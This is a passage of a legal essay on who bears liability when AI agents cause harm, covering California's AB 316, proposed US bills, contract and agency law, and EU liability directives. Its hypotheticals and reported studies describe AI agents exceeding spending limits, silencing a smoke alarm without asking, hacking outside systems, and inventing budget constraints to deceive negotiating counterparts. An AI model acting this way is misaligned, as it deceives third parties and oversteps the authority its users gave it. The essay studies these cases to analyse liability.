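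Under AB 316, the developer in the barista's case may not argue that it owes nothing because the assistant ordered the chemical by itself. It may still argue that no reasonable developer could have foreseen such an order, that the wholesaler had mislabelled the bottle, or that the deployer had switched off a filter. The foreseeability argument can use almost the same facts as the barred defence. A lawyer could tell the jury that the model found a strategy nobody at the company had anticipated, without saying "autonomously". Judges will have to decide when such evidence amounts to the barred defence. AB 316 therefore removes only part of the advantage in court of describing AI as an agent.

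The preserved arguments match the opponents' objections. *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of an earlier version of the bill without the second subdivision, lists two opponents, the technology trade group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce. They accepted the bill's aim but feared that courts would exclude any evidence about an AI system that bore on causation, foreseeability or other parties' fault. The committee replied that plaintiffs would still have to prove every element of their claims and that defendants could still present rebuttal evidence. The Children's Advocacy Institute, a co-sponsor, wrote that Senate amendments then removed the opposition and that the legislature passed the bill unanimously.

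The California Senate Judiciary Committee found no case in which a defendant had won with the barred defence. Its one example of an attempt came from Canada, where Air Canada argued that its chatbot was a separate legal entity and lost. The law is therefore mainly preventive. The Children's Advocacy Institute predicted that it would spare plaintiffs years of motions, appeals and fights over documents. It should spare them those disputes over the pure autonomy defence, but the parties will still fight over documents that show what the developer could have foreseen.

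### The federal bills

The *AI LEAD Act*, which US Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would go further by defining every AI system as a product. Its findings nonetheless describe AI systems as products that "shift decision-making power and responsibility away from humans". The bill thus treats an AI system as both a decision-maker and a product whose maker can be liable for its decisions.

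Several of its provisions would limit what a developer could gain from its choice of words:

- The definition of "design" includes "unexpected skills or behaviors that appear in the covered product". That would make it harder to argue that emergent behaviour, which nobody deliberately programmed, was not part of the design. The same definition begins with "intended or known" characteristics, however, so a developer could still argue over behaviour that it had not discovered.
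- An express warranty can arise from any material "description relating to a covered product". A company that advertised an assistant as able to handle purchases safely could be liable if it did not.
- A deployer, which under the bill includes anyone who uses an AI system, takes on a developer's liability if it substantially modifies the system or intentionally misuses it. Otherwise the court must dismiss it from the case if the developer is present and able to pay. Ana's failure to read an order would not be intentional misuse.
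- Developers could not use contracts to limit liability unreasonably, and "harm" includes financial injury. Ana might then recover her $3,600 for the coffee beans despite the $240 cap.

Under Durbin and Hawley's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, victims could sue for negligent design, failure to warn, breach of warranty, or strict liability for an unreasonably dangerous defect. The bill has no separate claim for manufacturing defects (Drug and Device Law Blog, 2025). In a design claim, the victim would normally have to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, unless the design was manifestly unreasonable. In a warning claim, the victim would have to show that the developer knew of the risk or should have foreseen it from the science of the time. A developer could therefore not escape liability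 merely by skipping tests that any competent company would have run. The bill would apply even to harm that occurred before its enactment, as long as the victim sued afterwards.

The next two proposals followed a series of intrusions by AI models into outside computer systems. On October 1, 2026, Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law. *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) describes the bill as already introduced. At a Senate hearing the day before the announcement, law professor Paul Ohm said that existing law struggles with hacking by AI agents because no human intended the crime. According to the Chinese-language report *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), the bill would make operators criminally and civilly liable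 if they know that their agent will recklessly cause hacking damage. Developers would be liable if they failed to build reasonable safeguards and knew or should have known that the agent was capable of hacking.

The two tests give operators and developers different incentives to investigate. An operator has a defence if it does not know what its agent will do, so it has a reason not to find out, but a developer has no such defence if it should have known. Neither test requires the software to have intended anything, because fault depends on what a person or company knew or should have known.

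Representative Lori Trahan released the third proposal, the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act, on October 7. In her press release, available through Targeted News Service, she calls it a discussion draft, which is an earlier stage than a bill before Congress. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that the act would make it easier for third parties, such as the barista, to sue developers whose agents harm them.

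None of the three had become law by early December 2026. Any that have not passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027 will lapse, though members can reintroduce them. Democrats won control of both chambers in November and are preparing new bills on AI testing and liability, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026). The Trump administration has preferred to rely on existing law. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House adviser David Sacks both argue that existing liability law would work better than new rules. Legal experts told her that it may be too weak, and that few precedents establish who pays when a rogue agent causes harm.

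### Where scholars make the label matter

Herbosch is closer to the administration's view, since he argues that existing tort law can cope with AI agents. He thinks it hardly matters whether the AI is labelled an agent or a tool, because a court can decide whether the developer took reasonable precautions or could have chosen a safer design without deciding whether the assistant "acted". The barista's case supports him, because ordinary doctrine defeats the autonomy defence at almost every step. But even if existing law is adequate in principle, victims can go unpaid for years while courts work out how to apply it. Weil (2026), in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, disagrees with Herbosch and calls for three changes in the law.

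Ketan Ramakrishnan offers a qualified defence of negligence, which is appealing partly because it focuses on what the developer did, including how it tested and what safeguards it left out. With Gregory Smith and Conor Downey, he argued in *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages* (2024) that developers who fall short of the industry's leading safety practices may greatly increase their exposure to liability. That would weaken the incentive to stay ignorant of a system's risks, provided that leading companies test thoroughly. If they all avoided a test that might embarrass them, a plaintiff could not use industry practice to show that the test was necessary. She would need an expert to persuade the court that the whole industry had been careless. Whether a developer describes its AI as an agent or a tool also bears on foreseeability.

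Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin call AI systems "agents" in the title of *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents without Intentions* (2024), but they want the law to hold the people and companies behind those systems responsible. Many legal rules depend on what someone intended. If AI systems have no intentions, a company could escape those rules by giving the work to software instead of an employee. Ayres and Balkin therefore want the law to apply objective standards, such as reasonable care, so that nobody owes less care because they replaced a human agent with an AI one.

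Their argument matters most for wrongs that require intent, such as fraud and hacking. It changes little for the barista, because negligence does not require that the developer or the assistant intended her injury. Calling the assistant a "risky agent" also leaves open how a court should divide damages among the developer, the deployer and Ana, who are all in some sense responsible for it.

Yao argues that liability should depend on the type of interaction between the human and the AI, not on whether the AI is called an agent or a tool. If the assistant suggests a chemical and Ana chooses it, she has used something like a tool. If the assistant orders a chemical overnight without asking her, she has delegated the choice, and more of the responsibility plausibly belongs to the companies that designed and sold the assistant.

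Because developers design the interaction, they could make delegation look like supervision by adding an "approve" button to every order. If Ana received 60 requests a day and approved nearly all of them within two seconds, the button would have done little for the barista's safety, but it would have given the developer a record of Ana's consent. A court applying Yao's approach would need to see how customers used the button, and the developer would hold most of that data.

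## Electronic agents in contract and agency law

Tort law covers the barista's injury, but Ana's $4,000 coffee order falls under contract law, where lawyers have argued about unsupervised software since the 1990s. A contract traditionally needs an offer and an acceptance, each expressing somebody's will. By the 1990s, large companies were letting their computers trade with each other. A carmaker's computer would send an order when parts ran low, and the supplier's computer would confirm it and start the shipment, without a human reading either message. If nobody at the supplier knew about the order, it was unclear who had accepted it, or whether there was a contract.

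### How statutes made the contracts binding

American states usually handle contracts made by software under the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), or UETA, a model statute. Every state except New York has adopted it, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, a law firm's guide. UETA defines an electronic agent as a program or other automated means used "independently to initiate an action" or to respond to electronic messages, without an individual's review. Under Section 14, as enacted in the West Virginia Legislature's *Automated transaction* provision, two electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed the electronic agents' actions".

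Despite its name, an electronic agent under UETA "is a tool of that person" who employs it, as the drafters put it in their official comments. They reasoned that people are responsible for the results of their tools because a tool has no volition of its own. On this view, an order is attributed to Ana whether she types it herself, her employee types it with her permission, or her computer sends it when stock runs low. The drafters wanted to prevent anyone from attributing the order to the machine instead of to "the person operating or programing the machine". In 1999, one company often did both, whereas Ana operates an assistant that other companies programmed. A court would still very probably attribute the order to her, because it went out in her name and for her café.

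UETA's rules on mistakes give Ana little help because her own electronic agent made the error. If she had ordered the beans herself on the wholesaler's website, typed 100 bags instead of 10, and seen no confirmation screen, she could cancel by promptly reporting the error and returning the beans unused. But that protection covers only human errors made in dealing with someone else's electronic agent. She could still cancel her agent's order if she and the wholesaler had agreed on a procedure for catching errors, such as reconfirming unusually large orders, and only the wholesaler had skipped it. Otherwise she has to rely on the ordinary law of mistake.

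In their comments, the drafters anticipated software that acts "autonomously, and not just automatically", and invited courts to interpret the definition of an electronic agent accordingly. They did not indicate who should benefit, so a user could cite the passage to argue that the tool rule no longer covers her assistant, while a wholesaler could cite it to argue that the rule covers learning systems too.

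The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, codified in the U.S. Code's *Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce* chapter, stops courts from rejecting a contract solely because an electronic agent helped to form it. This applies only if the program's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound", and the Act leaves other law to determine when that is so.

UNCITRAL (2025), the United Nations body that drafts model commercial laws, dropped the word "agent" from its Model Law on Automated Contracting, which it adopted in July 2024 for countries to enact if they wish. The Model Law uses "automated systems" instead, and its official guide explains that the text also avoids the word "decision" so as not to imply that such systems have a will. Under article 7, the parties can agree on how to attribute a system's actions. If they have not, an action is attributed to the person who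 "uses the system for that purpose", and a surprising outcome alone does not change that. The guide suggests looking at who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. In Ana's case, the software firm controlled most of the settings, but Ana set the task and stood to receive the coffee.

Under an optional article, the wholesaler could not rely on the order if Ana could not reasonably have expected it and the wholesaler knew, or should have known, that she did not expect it. An order for $4,000 from a café that has bought $400 worth every month for two years might meet both conditions. Article 10, by contrast, prevents a party that breaks a rule from excusing itself solely by saying that it used an automated system, much like California's AB 316.

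UNCITRAL recognised that people increasingly contract through systems that other companies run, and it deliberately left claims against those companies to other law. UETA also governs only the two sides of a transaction. These rules therefore help the developer, because Ana must first pay the wholesaler and then recover the money from the developer, whose terms limit her to $240.

### Person, tool or legal agent

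Scholars were less willing to accept the tool rule, because it assumes that the software carries out its owner's wishes. Lawrence Solum's *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences* (1992) considered treating an AI as a legal person, and asked whether it could manage a trust. A trustee who mismanages the money has to compensate the beneficiaries, which an AI could not do because it owns nothing. Solum answered that insurance could provide the money. He took more seriously the worry that an AI would lack the judgement to handle unforeseen circumstances. The European Parliament revived the idea of personhood in 2017, when it suggested a status of "electronic persons" for advanced robots.

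*Can Computers Make Contracts?* (Allen and Widdison, 1996) compares legal personhood for computers with smaller changes to the law. Courts could pretend that a computer merely passes on its owner's messages, but that becomes harder to believe once the program works out the terms itself. They could instead accept the owner's general intention to trade through the computer, without requiring an intention to make each particular contract. UETA comes close to this approach, because the decision to deploy the system supplies the intent that the law requires (Gervais and Nay, *The Phantom Agent*, 2026).

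Ian Kerr (1999) drew only on the part of agency law that governs the relationship between a principal and outsiders. The other part governs the relationship between principal and agent, which depends on consent and duties. Disputes over automated orders almost always concern outsiders, so a court can ask whether the user gave the program authority without asking whether the program agreed to anything. Kerr's approach also avoids a weakness of granting programs legal personhood, which would let a user argue that some other "person" had made the offer.

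Anthony Bellia (2001) used theories of why promises bind to examine whether courts should enforce contracts made by electronic agents. The case for enforcing an order that no human chose is weak if promises bind because the promisor willed them, but strong if they bind because other people reasonably rely on them, at least until the order looks like an obvious error.

The American Law Institute rejected the agency approach in its 2006 Restatement. Under a comment to section 1.04, programs are instrumentalities of their users and cannot be principals or agents, and an unforeseen malfunction has the same legal consequences for the user as the failure of any other instrument. Section 3.05 also assumes that an agent is a person. However, the Restatement does not bind judges and describes only the current law.

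Samir Chopra and Laurence White argued in *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011) for changing that position by letting capable programs be legal agents without making them full legal persons. Roman law offers a precedent, since slaves were not legal persons but could make contracts that bound their owners. Chopra and White thought the tool rule was too harsh on users because it binds them to almost anything the software does. Under their approach, the program's authority would limit what binds the user. Courts could also distinguish between a user who gave careless instructions, a program that generalised wrongly from sensible ones, and a program that broke down. Ana's assistant probably generalised wrongly, by treating a discount as more important than a limit.

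Courts that treat a program as an agent would also attribute the information it holds to its principal, as agency law generally does with facts that a human agent learns on the job. Suppose a company's purchasing program records in its log that an order exceeds the approved limit, then places the order anyway. If the program is considered a tool, the log is evidence of what the company could have discovered, but if it is considered an agent, a court could hold that the company already knew, even if no employee had read the log. That rule would give companies a reason either to monitor their logs closely or to keep fewer of them.

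### What the assistant had authority to do

If a court treated Ana's assistant as a legal agent, it would ask what authority the assistant had. Under the American Law Institute's definition, an agent has actual authority to act when it reasonably believes, from what the principal has communicated, that the principal wants it to act that way. Software may have no beliefs, but a court could ask what a reasonable person would have understood from the same instructions. "Spend no more than $400" is easy to interpret. Kolt gives a harder example, in which a user tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail platform within a few months. The instruction does not specify which platforms the agent may use, when it should ask for permission, or whether it may delegate work to other agents.

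Describing the assistant as an agent helps Ana here, because she can argue that it exceeded its authority. It helps a deployer in the same way when the deployer is the principal, for example if its own sales program offers customers a discount that management never approved. The developer gains nothing directly, since it is not a party to either contract, and it could face a claim. A human agent who claims authority he lacks normally has to compensate the outsider who believed him, but software cannot pay compensation, so the wholesaler would have a reason to pursue the companies behind it.

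Apparent (or ostensible) authority protects outsiders who believe an agent has authority, but only if that belief is traceable to something the principal said or did. If Ana linked the assistant to her wholesale account and paid for its earlier orders, the wholesaler can ignore a private limit it never heard about. Cancelling her subscription would not be enough to protect her either, because apparent authority lasts until the wholesaler can no longer reasonably believe the assistant has authority to act for her.

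Apparent authority works against deployers that put software in front of customers. A company that presents its chatbot as able to quote prices has itself created the customer's belief that it can, which is one reason Air Canada's attempt in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* to deny responsibility for what its chatbot said was so unattractive. Developers fare better because their advertising is not a statement by the user. Even a bold claim that an assistant can "handle purchasing" cannot by itself give the assistant authority to bind the user.

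It makes little difference whether a court applies the rules on tools or the rules on agents when an error is glaring, because apparent authority, UNCITRAL's optional article and the law of mistake all depend heavily on whether the other side should have realised that something was wrong. The same issue arose in *Quoine v B2C2*, a Singapore case about mispriced cryptocurrency trades.

The label matters more when the assistant finds a new supplier. Suppose it orders $600 worth of beans in Ana's name from a wholesaler she has never dealt with, and nothing about the order looks odd. Under the tool rule, Ana has to pay. Under agency law, the assistant lacked actual authority, and it may also have lacked apparent authority if Ana had never said or done anything that reached this wholesaler. The wholesaler would then bear the loss. But if the assistant had hidden that it was buying for someone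 else, the Restatement's rule on undisclosed principals would stop Ana from relying on her private limit.

### Employees, contractors and independent conduct

Authority mainly determines who has to honour a contract. For injuries, the closest part of agency law is vicarious liability. In *AI Entities as AI Agents* (2021), Anat Lior proposes extending it by analogy, so that the person or company behind an AI system would be liable for what it does, as an employer is for an employee. The barista would not have to prove that this person or company had been careless, but she would still have to show that the assistant did something that would be wrongful if a human did it, such as ordering a chemical without checking what it was.

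An employer is liable for an employee's conduct only if it falls within the scope of employment. For example, the employer is liable if a delivery driver crashes on his route, but not if he crashes after taking the van on holiday. Section 7.07 of the American Law Institute's Restatement excludes anything an employee does on a separate course of his own without meaning to benefit the employer. This could give principals a reason to exaggerate how misaligned their AI was, because the more a model seems to have had aims of its own, the more it resembles the driver on holiday. A company that would normally prefer to call its AI a tool might tell a court that the AI had pursued a private goal.

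Gervais and Nay gave an AI agent the task of building a server with a login system, then introduced obstacles such as missing software, denied permissions and corrupted settings. Across 50 trials, the agent often changed its method and sometimes gave up, but it never switched to a different goal. If AI agents usually behave like this, most of the harm they cause will come from how they pursue the assigned task, and will therefore fall within the scope of employment.

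In their other experiment, two AI agents negotiated a software licence 100 times. The agents invented budget ceilings and cost constraints without being told to deceive. A seller who accepted a lower price because of an invented ceiling could argue that the buyer is liable, since principals are generally liable for misrepresentations that their agents make with actual or apparent authority. Describing the AI as an agent hurts the deployer here, because the lie served the task that the deployer had assigned.

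These results come from one programming task and one kind of negotiation. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, designed and ran most of the work with little human direction. The programming task produced no change of goal in 50 trials, but that is consistent with a true rate of up to about 6%. A deployer handling a million orders a year could still see many cases that look like independent conduct.

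Under section 7.07, a court would identify the employer by asking who "controls or has the right to control" how the work is done, the same test that separates employees from independent contractors. Matthew Oliver's worry that operators could escape liability by failing to control their programs is only partly justified, because a deployer that could rewrite the assistant's instructions or switch it off has the right to control it, even if it never uses that right.

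A company has to give up the power to control its model to lose the right to control it. A developer that runs its model on its own servers can monitor it, retrain it and shut it down, and a plaintiff could cite each of those abilities as evidence of control. A developer that publishes its model for anyone to download has far less control afterwards. If courts adopted the employer analogy without adjusting the control test, they would favour the developer that had kept the fewest means of stopping a harmful model.

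In most cases, though, the deployer would look more like the employer, because it sets the tasks and writes the standing instructions. When one business lends a worker to another, courts ask which of them controlled the work at the time of the accident. A developer could argue that it had likewise lent its model to the deployer. Describing the AI as an agent would then help the developer by shifting liability to the deployer. The deployer could respond that the AI was more like a contractor, but it could still face claims that it had chosen or supervised the AI carelessly. Gabison and Xian add that when an AI agent passes work to other AI agents it has chosen, the claim against the human principal is more likely to be for careless supervision than for careless selection.

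### Whether a penniless agent gives its principal a way out

Critics of describing AI as an agent object that software, unlike a human agent, cannot owe duties or pay damages. Its principal, they argue, would still gain all the defences of agency law, and could claim that the agent lacked authority, acted outside its employment or was only a contractor. A third party would have to overcome those defences but could not sue the software as well.

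Gervais and Nay reply that autonomy "typically shifts risk toward the principal". Someone who delegates discretion accepts the risk of how the agent uses it. An instruction to "negotiate the best available terms" gives broad actual authority, and broad standing instructions similarly widen the scope of employment. On their view, a company that gives its AI more freedom should expect to be liable for more of what it does.

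The critics are largely right about contracts, and Gervais and Nay are largely right about injuries. In contract, the tool rule already binds the user to nearly everything the software agrees to, so agency law can do little except reduce what she owes. In tort, someone who uses a tool usually pays only if she was careless, so the employer rule can do little except increase her liability.

Suppose a company's AI agents place $1 million of unwanted orders a year and cause $1 million of injuries. Under tool framing, the company pays for all the orders and, say, the 30% of injuries for which victims can prove carelessness, a total of $1.3 million. Under agent framing, it might escape 10% of the orders for lack of authority but pay for 80% of the injuries, a total of $1.7 million. Agent framing would be cheaper for a company whose AI buys a great deal and rarely hurts anyone. Any principal would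 pay least by using agent framing in contract disputes and tool framing in injury cases, which would cost the company in this example $1.2 million.

A more dependable way to avoid liability already exists, whether AI is called an agent or a tool. Gervais and Nay note that the law of several US states allows an AI system to run a limited liability company without continuous human oversight. Such a company is a legal person, so it can be a principal, and its owners can leave it with very little money to pay damages. Courts sometimes make owners who abused a company's separate legal status pay, but victims cannot count on that. Requiring insurance or minimum capital would address this more directly than ruling on whether software can be an agent.

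The missing duties are harder to replace. Kolt uses agency theory to explain why AI agents are risky. They may have information their users lack, act on vague authority, serve someone else's interests or delegate work further. But he doubts that the usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work, because they suit humans better than software that acts very fast and for reasons nobody can interpret. Desai and Riedl would therefore use agency law as a list of harms for engineers to prevent. Much of the control could come from APIs, the interfaces through which one program sends requests to another. A wholesaler's API could, for example, reject any order above a limit that Ana had registered, however her assistant had assessed the discount.

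An interface can enforce a spending limit more easily than loyalty. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) identifies loyalty and the treatment of third parties as central concerns of agency law that computer science has neglected. Suppose the software firm takes a commission from certain wholesalers and adjusts the assistant to favour them. A human buyer who secretly did this would breach his duty to Ana, but the assistant owes her no duty. Ana would do better to argue that the firm itself agreed to act as her agent and used the assistant as its tool. If a court accepted that, her claim would be against a firm that owed her loyalty and might have the money to pay damages. The firm's terms would probably deny any such relationship, and a court would have to decide whether the firm's conduct had created one anyway.

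## The European Union's liability proposals, 2017 to 2026

The European Union has spent almost ten years drafting new liability rules for AI, while American courts mostly adapt old ones. EU institutions considered holding the robot itself liable, then its operator, and then any company that a victim could prove, with some help from the court, had been careless. None of those plans became law, but the EU did extend strict product liability to software, for products that reach the market from 9 December 2026.

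Suppose Jonas, who lives in Hamburg, buys a home assistant after that date. It controls his lights, heating and smoke alarms, and adapts to his habits. Frying sets off the kitchen alarm several times a week, and Jonas dismisses it each time. After four months the assistant starts silencing the alarm without asking. One night a pan catches fire, the alarm stays quiet, and smoke injures Jonas and his guest Mira, causing €100,000 of harm to him and €40,000 to her. The maker says that nobody programmed the assistant to silence the alarm and that it learned to do so on its own.

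### Electronic persons

The European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017) is a non-binding resolution asking the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, to propose a law. Parliament reasoned that the more autonomous robots are, the less they are "simple tools in the hands of other actors". It concluded that traditional liability rules would not suffice once robots could make autonomous decisions, because those rules would not identify who should pay. That conclusion was too strong, since a buyer can identify the maker from the box, and Parliament itself acknowledged that manufacturers, operators, owners or users could be strictly liable for what a robot does.

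Parliament asked the Commission to study several options, including a long-run status for the most sophisticated robots as "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". It also listed compulsory insurance and compensation funds, which could have provided the money, and limited liability for manufacturers and owners who paid into a fund. If Jonas's assistant had been an electronic person with a €50,000 fund, and the victims had no claim beyond it, the maker would have saved €90,000 by convincing a court that the assistant had made its own decision. No later EU proposal would have rewarded makers so directly for describing AI as an agent.

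More than 150 experts in robotics, law, medicine and ethics objected to electronic personhood in an open letter to the Commission, calling it "ideological and nonsensical and non-pragmatic" (Euronews, 2018). They feared that it could breach human rights and accused Parliament of a superficial understanding of self-learning machines. According to the Irish Times' *Robotics experts tell EU to stop relying on science fiction*, the status would in practice shift responsibility from the owner or manufacturer to the robot. The letter also disputed the premise that humans could not be liable for autonomous, self-learning robots (RENFORCE Blog, 2018). The Commission never proposed electronic personhood.

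In a less famous paragraph of the resolution, Parliament said that a trainer's responsibility should grow with the robot's autonomy and the length of its training, but that courts should not confuse trained skills with skills the robot had taught itself. This would have given developers a reason to describe harmful behaviour as self-taught. It might also have discouraged safety training, because a company that spent an extra year training its assistant to be safe might owe more than a competitor that did not.

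Other parts of the resolution worked against those incentives. Parliament wanted advanced robots to carry a "black box" recording their transactions and the logic behind their decisions. It also insisted that no future law should reduce a victim's compensation merely because a "non-human agent" caused the harm.

### Making the operator pay

The European Commission's proposed *AI Liability Directive* (2022) drew on the work of an expert group that the Commission set up in 2018. In its November 2019 report, the group rejected legal personality for machines because existing people and companies could be held responsible for any harm. It recommended strict liability for those who operate risky technology such as robots in public spaces. It also thought that someone who uses an autonomous system in place of a human helper should be as liable for the system as they would have been for the helper.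 This argument relies on framing the system as an agent, but it increases the user's liability.

The experts were equally strict with manufacturers. A manufacturer that still controlled updates would have been liable for defects that appeared after sale, even if science could not have discovered them. Manufacturers would also have had to build in logging where proportionate. If a log was missing, or the victim could not get reasonable access to it, the court would have presumed whatever the victim needed the log to prove. Jonas would therefore have found it easier to sue over an assistant that kept no record of why it silenced the alarm than over one with a complete record.

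Parliament took up the idea of operator liability in a resolution of 20 October 2020, which contained a full draft regulation. The draft would have listed high-risk AI systems in an annex, made their operators strictly liable, and required those operators to carry insurance. It would have capped the compensation they owed at €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for property damage and certain other losses. Operators of other systems would have been liable unless they could show they were not at fault.

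An operator could not escape liability in either case by arguing that its AI system had caused the harm autonomously. California's AB 316 included a similar rule five years later. However, the draft defined an operator as anyone who exercised some control over the risk and benefited from the system, which could have included Jonas. If his assistant was not on the high-risk list, Mira could have sued him, and he would have had to show that he chose, monitored and updated it with care. The draft removed the advantage of describing AI as an agent, but the maker still had a reason to emphasise how much control the household had.

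### The AI Liability Directive

The Commission chose a less ambitious plan. In September 2022 it proposed two directives, which are EU laws that member states must write into national law. One revised the rules on product liability. The other, the AI Liability Directive, covered claims based on fault. It kept each country's definition of fault and changed only how victims could prove their cases.

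The Commission worried about cases in which a person's careless act leads to damage through an AI system. A victim might prove that a company had been careless but not that its carelessness produced the AI's output. The company could take advantage of this by pointing out that nobody can explain the model's behaviour.

Suppose Lena applies for a job and an AI recruitment system wrongly rejects her. The EU's AI Act, which sets safety requirements for AI, treats such systems as high-risk. Lena suspects that the provider never checked its training data for bias.

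**Disclosure (Article 3).** Lena could ask a court to order the provider or user of a high-risk system to disclose relevant evidence. She would need enough facts to make her claim plausible, and the court could order only what was necessary and proportionate, with protection for trade secrets. If she had first made every proportionate attempt to get the evidence from the defendant, she could also seek it from a provider or user she was not suing. The court could also order a provider or user to preserve evidence. If a defendant disobeyed either kind of order, the court would presume that it had breached its duty of care, but the defendant could try to rebut that presumption. EU Law Analysis (2023) notes that the AI Act proposal gave victims no comparable right to evidence.

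**Causation (Article 4).** Lena would still have to prove three things:

- The provider breached a relevant duty, such as the duty to check its training data. The presumption in Article 3 could help her here.
- The breach was reasonably likely to have influenced the system's output.
- The output, in this case the rejection, caused her loss.

The court would then presume that the breach had caused the output. The provider could rebut that presumption, for example by showing that the system still rejected her after engineers corrected the data.

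Under Article 4, the presumption did not apply to a high-risk system if the defendant showed that the victim could reasonably obtain enough evidence and expertise to prove causation herself. The Commission expected this exception to encourage good documentation, but it would have done so mainly for companies whose records were favourable or ambiguous. A company whose records proved Lena's case would gain nothing by escaping the presumption. For other systems, the presumption applied only if the court found causation excessively difficult to prove. Jonas's assistant would probably not have counted as high-risk, in which case he could not have used Article 3 either. A private user like Jonas would have faced the presumption only if he had materially interfered with the system's operation, or had failed to set its operating conditions when required and able to.

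The Commission chose not to propose strict liability. In the 233 responses to its consultation, citizens, consumer groups and academics strongly supported strict liability with compulsory insurance, while most businesses thought strict liability disproportionate. The Commission also argued that the kinds of AI product that might justify it were not yet widely on the market, and promised to revisit the question later.

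### Why the Commission withdrew it

Negotiations were slow. The Council of the EU's *AI Liability Directive* (2024) records that the Commission's staff updated the text to match the final AI Act. In February 2025, however, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and it completed the withdrawal later that year.

Industry groups had argued that the AI Act and the new product liability rules already did enough, and that a third set of rules would add cost and uncertainty. The Commission had predicted that common rules would prevent 27 diverging liability regimes and add between €500 million and €1.1 billion to the value of the EU's AI market. *AI Liability*, by Kullas and Harta of the think tank cep, criticised this economic case and doubted that harmonising rules on evidence would noticeably reduce distortions of competition. The Berlin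 law professor Gerhard Wagner (2026), in *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, an opinion for the German parliament, also thinks the Commission was right to abandon the plan.

Axel Voss, the German member of the European Parliament responsible for the proposal, replied that withdrawing it would leave legal uncertainty that benefited large technology companies. Consumer organisations argued that victims would still struggle to prove fault. The strongest evidence for their side was the Commission's own reason for needing two directives. Product liability covers certain kinds of damage, mainly to individuals, while the withdrawn proposal would have covered "any type of damage and any type of victim" that national law recognised.

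Lena's lost salary falls into that gap, as would Ana's overspend on coffee beans if her café were in Europe. Victims of such losses must rely on contract or on national fault rules, without the proposed help. Describing the AI as an agent therefore still has some value for a defendant, because it makes the link between a company's carelessness and the AI's output seem harder to prove.

### The revised Product Liability Directive

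The surviving half of the package became *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), which replaces a directive from 1985. As first published, the new directive applied to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and the old one to products placed before that date, so neither covered products placed on the day itself. A correction in May 2026 changed the new directive's wording to "after 8 December".

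Article 4 of the directive counts software as a product. The German government's bill to adopt the directive, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), explains that it does not matter how the maker supplies the software or how people use it. In the US, a developer may gain by describing its assistant as an agent that performs a service, but in Europe that description no longer takes the assistant out of strict liability. Free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt.

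Makers may still benefit from describing an AI system as an adviser. The EU's highest court ruled in the *Krone* case that a newspaper was not liable under the old directive for a column with dangerously wrong health advice, because information is not a product. Gerhard Wagner expects the same result when a chatbot gives the advice, since the new directive's preamble also excludes information. If Jonas's assistant silences the alarm, it is a product that behaved dangerously, but if it tells him that he can safely switch the alarm off, the maker can argue that it merely supplied information. Makers therefore have a new reason to prefer the adviser description, and perhaps to make the system ask the user to perform the last step.

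**What counts as a defect.** Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how the maker presented it, how people will foreseeably use it, and "any ability to continue to learn or acquire new features" after sale. People will foreseeably dismiss an alarm while frying, and few would expect an assistant to learn from this to stay silent in a fire. If a product is meant to prevent damage, as a smoke alarm is, its failure to do so also counts against it.

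Under Article 6, victims can claim compensation for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or private data. Jonas can claim for his injuries and his kitchen cupboards, but not for the assistant itself or a laptop he used only for work. The new rules remove a €500 deductible for property damage, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026). Under Article 15, the maker cannot limit its liability by contract, so a cap in its user terms would not bind Jonas.

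Article 8 makes the assistant's maker liable. The developer of the AI model inside the assistant is also liable if the model was defective, made the assistant defective, and was integrated with the maker's consent. The developer is not liable if it proves that the defect came from the assistant's design or from instructions the maker gave it, a defence that resembles the American one for makers of components that were not themselves defective. If the maker is outside the EU, Jonas can also sue the importer or the maker's authorised representative.

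Article 13 also limits what a maker can gain from tool framing. A court can reduce an injured person's compensation because of his own fault, but not because of a third party's. If a court decided that Jonas was 30% responsible because he kept dismissing the alarm, he would receive €70,000. Mira would still receive her full €40,000 from the maker. In many American states, the maker could have reduced her award by blaming Jonas.

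**Disclosure.** Under Article 9, a claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible can require the defendant to disclose relevant evidence "at the defendant's disposal". Disclosure must be necessary and proportionate, and judges must consider trade secrets. They can also order a party to present its evidence in an easily understandable form, so the maker could not simply hand Jonas several million lines of log files. Defendants can also obtain evidence from claimants, so Jonas must disclose his records of dismissed alarms if the maker shows that it needs them to defend itself.

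**Presumptions.** Jonas must normally prove the defect, the damage and the causal link. Article 10 requires the court to presume a defect in any of three situations:

- The maker fails to disclose relevant evidence.
- Jonas shows that the assistant broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage.
- An obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use.

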